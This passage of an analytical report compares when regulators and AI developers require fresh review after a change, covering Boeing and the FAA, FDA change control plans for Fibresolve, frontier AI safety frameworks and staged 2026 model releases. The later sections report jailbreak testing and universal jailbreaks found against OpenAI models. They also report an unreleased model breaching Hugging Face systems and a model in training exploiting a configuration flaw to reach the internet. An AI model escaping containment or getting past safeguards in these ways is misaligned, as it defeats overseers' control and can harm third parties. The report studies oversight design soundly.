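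Changes in working practice are harder to verify. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation against the unit's members was still possible. That risk could discourage disclosure, because an engineer who notices an unreported change may have to challenge a manager's decision.

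Congress also relaxed one of its deadlines. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for prioritising warnings to the crew. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, two further versions of the aircraft, lacked one and were still uncertified. That month, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing fit them and existing MAX aircraft with other safety improvements, including a way to silence false stall warnings.

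Reform of the Changed Product Rule has been slower. The Act required the FAA to make manufacturers evaluate how changes affect the whole aircraft, as JATR had recommended. The FAA has been working on this with foreign regulators because airliners certified in one country usually need acceptance in many others. By early 2025, more than four years after the Act, it had not issued a revised rule.

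## Medical software: approving later changes in advance

Like Boeing with MCAS, the manufacturer of a medical device is the first to judge whether a change needs further review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose patients. A manufacturer must ordinarily return to the FDA before making a significant change. Since 2022, the law has also let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve later changes in advance, along with the tests that each changed version must pass.

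### The ordinary rule

Many devices reach the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), which the FDA quotes in its guidance on device changes, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the intended use or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's examples include changes that introduce a risk of significant harm or significantly affect clinical performance.

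The manufacturer applies this test itself. If it decides that a change is not significant, it documents the change in its own records and proceeds, much as a nuclear operator does after screening a change out. If the change is significant, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) rather than supplement the existing one, although a shorter form is sometimes available.

This is manageable for a device whose design changes every few years. AI software is different because its manufacturer can improve it by retraining, which means adjusting the model on more patient data. Retraining may alter the result for any patient, so it is hard to rule out a significant effect on the device's effectiveness, even if the aim is greater accuracy. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months might need four submissions a year. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the FDA's alternative,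 makes the related point that traditional validation assumes a device will stay as it was when approved.

Manufacturers generally respond by locking their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release. A locked model is easier to assess, but it may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. The ordinary rule then delays any update to fix the problem.

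### What a change control plan contains

The FDA suggested an alternative in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Under section 360e–4 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan for its device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, changes consistent with it need no new submission. The agency wrote this exception into its regulations in *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024). The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in its first assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

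The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the edition before it, it recommends a plan in three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test it, and which results count as a pass.
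- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The guidance also covers software that updates itself automatically. The guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan has legal force because the exemption applies only to changes that follow the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current edition includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change.

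Congress attached two useful conditions. First, the FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell an inadequate product on the promise of a better version. Second, a manufacturer that claims a later device is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with a version changed later under the plan. Otherwise, small losses of accuracy could pass from one product to the next.

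A plan effectively widens the assessed limits before the expansion happens. Within those limits, the manufacturer tests a new version instead of filing a supplement. The manufacturer decides whether the version has passed and can release it without waiting for the FDA to check the result.

### A plan for lung-scan software

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans of patients who may have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a serious lung disease that is hard to diagnose. It returns either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence.

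The baseline assessment appears in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. In a test on 300 past patients, 83 of whom had IPF, the software flagged 41% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly left 87% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The FDA saw only a "small probable benefit" and had several doubts. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not hold for modern equipment, and the agency disagreed with the study's main statistical tests, which it thought favoured the device. It authorised Fibresolve in 2024 but required a further study after release.

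The original software used only CT scans. In June 2025 Imvaria applied to add a change control plan, and the FDA's record shows that the agency took 130 days to clear it. According to the clearance documents published by the FDA (2025), Imvaria may now make three kinds of change without a new submission:

- It may modify the model's architecture.
- It may train the model on new data.
- It may add other inputs, such as age, sex and lung function, as long as the software still uses the scans.

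Each changed version must perform at least about as well as the one before it and meet the same statistical standards as the original device. The FDA's public summary gives no numerical pass marks. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first update, does report them. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the study. It dates the plan to Fibresolve's original authorisation, although the FDA's records show that Imvaria added it in 2025.

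Version 2 combines the original model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients as before.

| Measure | Pass mark | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity compared with version 1 | No more than 10 points lower | 3.6 points higher (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
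| Specificity compared with version 1 | No more than 10 points lower | 1.4 points higher (95% interval −0.5 to +3.7) |
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 88.0% |

For the comparisons, the company must show statistically that any loss is smaller than 10 points. A measured loss below 10 points is not enough on its own. Version 2 passed every test. Its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan does not require one.

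### If a version fails

The FDA did not publish the plan's procedure for a failed test, but the statutory exemption covers only changes consistent with the plan, so it does not cover a version that misses a pass mark. In its clearance letter, the FDA warned Imvaria that a departure from the plan requires a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling the changed device without one would violate federal law.

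The company has to show statistically that sensitivity is above the 30% minimum, so a version must score higher than that in the test. In a hypothetical example with 83 IPF patients and the usual 5% significance level, a version must flag at least 33 of them, or 40%. Version 1 flagged 34 and version 2 flagged 37, so both meet this minimum.

Suppose version 3 flagged 34 patients and version 4 flagged 31. If each disagreed with its predecessor about as often as version 2 did with version 1, both would pass the comparison, because the interval for flagging three fewer patients would be roughly −9.1 to +1.2 points. But version 4 would fall below the fixed minimum. Imvaria could keep selling version 3 while it tried again, or submit version 4 to the FDA for ordinary review.

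The fixed minimum therefore catches a gradual decline that the comparisons would miss. The NRC's test for changes to nuclear plants sets no comparable limit on accident frequency. But the protection depends on how many patients are tested. With ten times as many, a measured sensitivity of about 33% would be enough to pass the 30% mark.

### What the tests leave open

Because the plan reuses the original standards, it carries over their weaknesses. Fibresolve's label restricts it to scans with slices no thicker than 3 mm, which only 137 of the 300 test patients had. In that group, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, with an interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the study did not show that specificity exceeds 80% on the scans doctors are supposed to use it for. The FDA had raised the same concern about version 1. The FAA likewise carried over weaknesses when it reused its 2022 accidents section for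 Starship.

Imvaria also reuses the same patients. If it tests several versions on them and keeps those that score well, the results will gradually become too favourable, even if it never trains a model on their scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation, but argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every update. That is probably right for a small change, but the argument weakens as Imvaria tests more versions. Adding recent patients to the test set could reduce the problem and would also address the FDA's worry about old scans.

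### How common the plans are

Few AI devices seem to have a plan so far. 510k Database's *PCCP*, an unofficial tally with data up to 2025, lists 113 submissions with authorised plans, including 37 in microbiology and 32 in radiology. FDA slides note that the law covers all types of device, so some of these submissions may not involve AI. Even if they all did, they would equal less than a tenth of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by mid-2025, which *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts at more than 1,247. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,500, according to *AEGIS*.

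Public records make it hard to judge whether updates made under these plans have been safe. An interviewee in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* complained of limited information about which devices had plans and what the plans contained. The FDA's database of adverse events also cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, as *AEGIS* points out, because such a loss is not a reportable event. A diagnostic tool could miss more patients each year without anyone filing a report, so a small number of reports would be weak evidence that the updates had worked well. The Fibresolve study does not settle the question either, because it compares two versions on old cases and does not follow patients after release.

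### Changes that nobody foresaw

A manufacturer can obtain advance approval only for changes it has thought of, and the FDA largely accepts this limit. Its slides on the guidance describe suitable changes as specific, testable and within the device's existing intended use. Other changes remain subject to the ordinary rule. For example, Imvaria would have to return to the FDA before marketing Fibresolve for children or as a way to rule out IPF. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that a plan is "not blanket permission" for new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model.

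A manufacturer can also seek approval for a plan, or for a revision to one, after its device is on sale, as Imvaria did. This lets it wait until it knows which changes it wants to make. An unforeseen change is still subject to the ordinary trigger for review. The objection would be much stronger if a plan replaced that trigger.

The limit gives manufacturers a reason to describe their changes broadly. In the public summary of Fibresolve's plan, "model architecture modification" could cover anything from a small adjustment to a different kind of model, though the full plan may be narrower. The broader the category, the less the FDA can know about the change it is approving and the more it has to rely on the tests.

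Those tests may also miss an unexpected effect of an expected change, as Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did. Adding lung function as an input to Fibresolve creates a new source of wrong answers, because a clinic might enter the wrong value. The public summary lists reduced performance as the risk of adding inputs and does not mention data entry. A test on carefully collected research records would reveal little about how often clinics make such mistakes.

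Some expansions involve no change to the software. If a hospital buys a new scanner that meets Fibresolve's specifications, the software's accuracy could shift even though Imvaria has done nothing that requires a new submission or a test under the plan. The FDA has to rely on other measures in such cases, such as the study of modern scans it required when it first authorised the device.

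## AI developers' safety frameworks: which events require a new evaluation

A maker of medical software with a change control plan tests each new version against standards that the FDA has accepted. Developers of the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models, also publish rules on when they will test a model again, but they write those rules themselves and can change them. These documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, cover a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and describe what the company will do as its models come closer to posing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a framework.

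Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first developers to adopt safety frameworks. Their frameworks originally set numerical triggers for a new evaluation, but all three developers have since replaced those triggers, mostly with judgements about how much a model has improved.

### The numerical triggers

The numbers measured effective compute. Training a model takes a certain amount of calculation, or compute, and developers keep finding methods that achieve the same result with less of it. Effective compute combines the two:

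E = C × A

Here C is the growth in compute since the last evaluated model, A is the improvement in training efficiency, and E is the growth in effective compute. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tripling both compute and training efficiency increases effective compute ninefold.

The table shows the original triggers. The last column is based on the assumption that effective compute grows ninefold a year, so growth by a factor of k takes 12 × ln k / ln 9 months.

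| Company and date | Growth in effective compute | Time limit | Months to reach the growth trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 7.6 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | None | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months | 9.8 |

The time limits applied to improvements made after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). At ninefold growth a year, a company that kept improving its model would reach the time limit well before the compute trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had no time limit, but it set a smaller growth factor, so evaluations would have been due nearly as often.

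Anthropic was the first of the three to loosen its numerical requirements. In October 2024 it extended the time limit to six months, saying the shorter limit had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer, because evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large the gap between a model and a danger threshold should be. The fourfold trigger lasted until Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite.

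By then, training compute had become a poorer guide to a model's capabilities. Developers had learned to make models more capable by letting them work longer on each answer, which uses compute after training and so doesn't raise the training total. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) points out that a proposed California law aimed at models above a certain training size would not have covered DeepSeek R1, a powerful Chinese model. Google DeepMind's head of governance told Semafor that evaluations also had to change because models were beginning to use tools and take on delegated tasks.

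OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI was releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. To keep up, OpenAI decided to rely on automated evaluations, with occasional deeper studies to check that those evaluations were working.

Outside assessors still value a fixed schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks developers down for lacking one. In December 2025 it scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The study graded what companies had written, so a company that often evaluates its models but hasn't promised to would score badly. That seems fair, since a company can quietly drop an unwritten practice when a launch is running late.

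### The current clauses

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify the company's new model Astra. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The comparison below therefore uses the April 2025 text for OpenAI, along with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

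| Part of the trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone watches | Capabilities and deployment conditions | Time since the last report, and how capable or risky new models are | First external release, then capabilities of later versions |
| Threshold | Earlier reports no longer reasonably apply | 3–6 months, or a "significantly" more capable or riskier model | A gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
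| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google DeepMind |
| When the review comes | Before deployment | On public release, or within 30 days of identifying a riskier internal model | Before the first external release, and again if a later version meets the threshold |
| What happens if the company ignores it | A board committee oversees decisions | Staff can report it, and outsiders check compliance about once a year | Limited external accountability |

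Nobody outside these companies can use the frameworks to stop a release, so none of the triggers is binding. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing also remains inside the companies. New laws in California and the European Union do affect the frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices fit those requirements, describing the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

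OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. This resembles the FCC's stop condition for Starlink, except that OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

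Google DeepMind's clause works more like the screening at a nuclear plant. Before it first releases a new frontier model, it runs a "critical capability assessment", which tests how close the model is to abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. For later versions, it asks two questions:

1. Does the new version have meaningful new capabilities, or perform materially better?
2. If so, could the improvement materially undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable?

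Another full assessment is necessary only if the answer to both questions is yes. For the first, Google DeepMind looks at factors such as the model's size, the kinds of input it accepts and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second, it may run shortened versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

The second question makes this screening weaker than the nuclear version, because Google DeepMind can skip the full assessment if it believes its earlier reasoning still holds. Deciding whether that reasoning holds is close to deciding whether the new version is safe, rather than whether it needs review.

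Google DeepMind partly makes up for this with "alert thresholds", set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. How low they need to be depends on how fast models improve, and the company may adjust them or test more often if progress speeds up. The old sixfold trigger directly limited the growth between tests. The new approach can respond to any kind of improvement, including one that needs little training, but an outsider can no longer work out when a test is due.

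When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case. In April 2026 an external review of the company's safety case on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, found it unclear what decision the case supported. This is a serious defect in a trigger for further review, because no one can tell which later steps go beyond a safety case without knowing whether it supports testing the model, using it inside the company or selling it to the public.

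*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version of the framework, describes that version as an improvement overall, particularly because it now tracks significant risks at a lower level of capability. But the commentary also describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

### Wider use of an unchanged model

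The clauses differ most when a company changes who can use a model or what it can reach without changing the model itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework expressly covers this case, treating a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions as a new deployment to assess if the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. Each can defeat safeguards that worked before. Customers might fine-tune a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and a company that has published the weights cannot take them back.

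The examples do not include growth in the number of users. For cybersecurity, however, OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale" internal deployment of a model at the High level, though the framework gives no figure for that scale.

Google DeepMind's two questions concern only capability, but the scope of the deployment is one factor in the company's decision about whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Suppose it accepts a risk partly because only a few organisations will have the model. If it then offers the same model to everyone, that reason no longer holds, but the answer to the first question is still no because the model's capabilities haven't changed.

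Google DeepMind's framework also leaves unclear whether a model already given to early testers needs a full assessment before its public release. The company may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if it would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a critical level. The trigger refers to the "first external deployment", and a public release may not count as the first if testers have already had the model. The sensible reading is that the exemption ends when the company opens the model to the public, but the clause would be clearer if it named the wider release as well.

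There is a good argument for considering only capability when deciding whether a model needs a new evaluation. Google DeepMind tries to test a model with the tools, extra computing time and supporting software that people are likely to combine with it later. If the first assessment covers the model with a web browser, adding the browser after release stays within the assessed limits. The company has in effect reviewed the change in advance, as the FDA does with a change control plan.

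This works better for tools than for user numbers. A capability test shows what a model can do, but the chance that somebody gets past its safeguards grows with use. Tests may also fail to represent ordinary use. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

Anthropic reports on risk mainly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it identifies an internal model whose risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. Wider use of a public model whose capabilities are unchanged does not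 by itself require an extra analysis.

A regular report should still cover such an expansion eventually. Each report describes the company's models and activities on a date up to 30 days before publication, so an expansion the day after that date might not appear until the next report. With six months between reports, the longest delay is about seven months. Nuclear plants report only every two years, but their operators need permission in advance for more significant changes, whereas Anthropic can report all of its changes afterwards.

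Some of Anthropic's thresholds depend on use. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can work autonomously and covertly well enough that they could plausibly sabotage something important. A model could cross this threshold by gaining access, without new training. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety, and later perhaps in government. A Risk Report must also cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

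These describe a dangerous expansion better than a count of users would, but "extensive access" is hard to measure. A company can extend a model's permissions one system at a time, and the policy doesn't specify which permission would make its access extensive.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule against training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. It dropped this rule in version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). The company now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

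Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moved, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

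Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
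| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |

Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. They don't cover a model that could help with biological weapons but not automate research, although Anthropic has separate plans to protect such models. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. This lets the company be more careful than its policy requires, but outsiders can't predict when it will pause.

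*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep.

That is a reasonable defence of the new wording, and Anthropic's concern about competition is serious. The competitive problem arises because each developer sets its own trigger. A nuclear operator that waits for the NRC does not fall behind a less careful competitor, because the same rule applies to both. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

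Outsiders have a smaller role for now. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management, can also request a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot block a deployment. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers, both its board and the Trust must approve the report.

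Anthropic can also change the thresholds. It published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version changed the rules for extra analyses. The July version clarified that Anthropic will not treat the automated research threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. That may be right, but the rule also makes the trigger less likely to apply. The board approves each revision and Anthropic publishes a list of changes, which makes the process more open. By contrast, when the NRC rewrote its test for nuclear plants in 1999, it first had to consult the public, and plant operators could not adopt the new version on their own.

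### OpenAI's reviews between stages

An evaluation triggered by public release comes too late to prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since described a series of reviews that begin before anyone outside the company uses a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The table's details on internal deployment come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post.

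| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated test environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | The model's alignment, system safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and system safeguards |

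Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment during training, so it relies more on isolation at that stage. Once employees use the model for practical work, isolation offers less protection, and the company needs better evidence of alignment. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

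Under this trigger, wider access alone requires a review. A model unchanged since its last test needs one before employees can use it and another before customers can. Anthropic's policy is slower in one comparable case, allowing the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it identifies a riskier model already in internal use.

OpenAI makes the decisions itself. Under the 2025 framework, its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The November post states that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear whether every move between stages goes to either of them. The check would be stronger if the group had to approve each move, and stronger still if leadership could not overrule it.

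The standard of evidence is also unsettled. In September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If a company has not decided what evidence would make a model fail, it can require a review at every stage and still pass most models.

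Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is willing to pause its work for safety reasons. It held back GPT‑6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. IT之家 reported that OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a configuration flaw on 20 September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI has also built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. These measures took the company time, so they are stronger evidence than a written promise. But OpenAI chose when to stop and resume, and the September suspension followed a failure that its earlier precautions had not prevented.

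The three stages also treat external deployment as one step, even if a company releases a model to a few selected organisations first and to the general public weeks later. OpenAI's 2025 clause on deployment conditions could require another review between the two releases, but only if OpenAI decides that its earlier reports no longer apply.

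## The staged AI model releases of 2026: what was reviewed before access widened

In 2026, AI developers often released new models externally in two stages, to an initial group and then to more people days or weeks later. They usually describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards in a document called a system card. When access widens, they can amend the card or publish an addendum.

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are detailed enough for readers to compare one release stage with the next. When the company opened GPT-5.5 to software developers, it added a description of extra safeguards. When it opened GPT-5.6 to the public, it published new results from outside testers. In both cases, it widened access even though British government testers had recently defeated its safeguards and had not confirmed that the fixes worked.

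### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company feared the model could power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. It therefore gave access, under the name Project Glasswing, to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco.

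Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the whole software industry needed time to prepare, and he found it reasonable to restrict access to security researchers.

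Anthropic documented the model in a 244-page card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release, so reviewers had no launch date to meet. But outsiders also had no way to know what would have to happen before Anthropic let more people use the model.

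Anthropic restricted access because it wanted software makers to fix their products, so a suitable trigger might have been based on how many of the serious vulnerabilities they had repaired. Testing the model again would not have shown this.

In June, Anthropic publicly released a separately named model, Fable 5, and a government directive then took it offline. The directive shows that someone other than the developer could stop a deployment, but it was not a binding trigger, because the government acted only after people were using the model.

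### GPT-5.5: one day between stages

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April to subscribers of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, after nearly 200 early-access partners had tried the model. It held the model back from its API, which lets other businesses build a model into their own products. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) said that API deployments "require different safeguards" and promised access "very soon". OpenAI opened the API on 24 April.

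The API is a new setting for the model. If a ChatGPT user repeatedly asks for help with an attack, OpenAI can suspend the account. An API customer may serve thousands of users, and suspending that customer would cut them all off. OpenAI also planned to let the API version take in up to one million tokens (fragments of words) at a time, compared with 400,000 in Codex.

OpenAI amended its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 24 April to cover the API. It added three paragraphs to the passage on action against individual accounts, which had contained nothing specific to API customers. A customer can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against an individual user. For customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity work, OpenAI was also arranging either to keep suspicious content for its investigators or to exchange information about threats.

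These measures fit the new setting, but the added paragraphs include no test of how well they work, and customers don't have to use the identifier. The one-day interval left little time for testing. OpenAI had probably prepared most of the safeguards before the first release. If so, the delay served more to finish arrangements with customers than to gather evidence.

One important test was unfinished when the API opened. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many different forbidden requests. After six hours of expert work, it found one that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards but gave UK AISI a wrongly configured version, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

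OpenAI also reported that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate campaigns by outside testers. This shows that OpenAI had dealt with those attacks, but UK AISI might still have found another. A trigger that required the institute to confirm the fix would have delayed the API release, and possibly the ChatGPT release too.

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computation for each answer. OpenAI generally relied on the results for GPT-5.5, and tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. This is a form of screening but, unlike at a nuclear plant, no regulator inspects a sample of the decisions.

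### GPT-5.6: about 20 partners

On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview of Sol, its most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna, offering them to a small group of partners through the API and Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) puts the number of partners at about 20 and links the restriction to an executive order on AI.

The US government had asked for the limited start. The Next Web reports that officials approved each partner individually, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government. It is therefore unclear whether officials could veto OpenAI's choice of first customers or were only told whom it had chosen.

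OpenAI assessed much more than this small deployment. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes safeguards built to deliver the models "at scale, around the world", and some of the company's tests directly addressed public use. The first Starship assessment, by contrast, left the assessment of a larger programme for later.

In one of these tests, OpenAI simulated the release of Sol on ChatGPT. It took a sample of ChatGPT users' past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the final answer in each, and used automatic grading to count the answers that broke OpenAI's rules. The results suggested that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would break the harassment policy before any other safeguard intervened. Overall, OpenAI expected about as many violations as with GPT-5.5. The only significant changes were a rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and a fall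 in bad answers on mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

OpenAI checked the method by also simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's actual behavior. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, far smaller than in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, although those concerned much rarer events. The simulation left out Terra and Luna, conversations that included images, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It is also better suited to ordinary use than to attacks, because people who want to misuse a new model will try methods that do not appear in old conversations.

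OpenAI used more than 700,000 computing hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, an attacker could complete with the best jailbreak it found.

| Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak and no blocking | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the first safeguards | 10.0% |
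| With the jailbreak and the strengthened safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so an attacker who got it past the safeguards could have used nearly all of that ability. The final 0% applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied and fixed, and does not measure how well the safeguards would work against an unfamiliar one.

### GPT-5.6: thirteen days later

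OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and, as it had promised in June, published an updated *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with new sections on outside tests of the safeguards. Four private organisations had begun looking for jailbreaks on 3 June, 23 days before the preview, and continued for more than a month, so they were still testing when the first partners received the model. OpenAI reported that before the public release it had dealt with everything they found.

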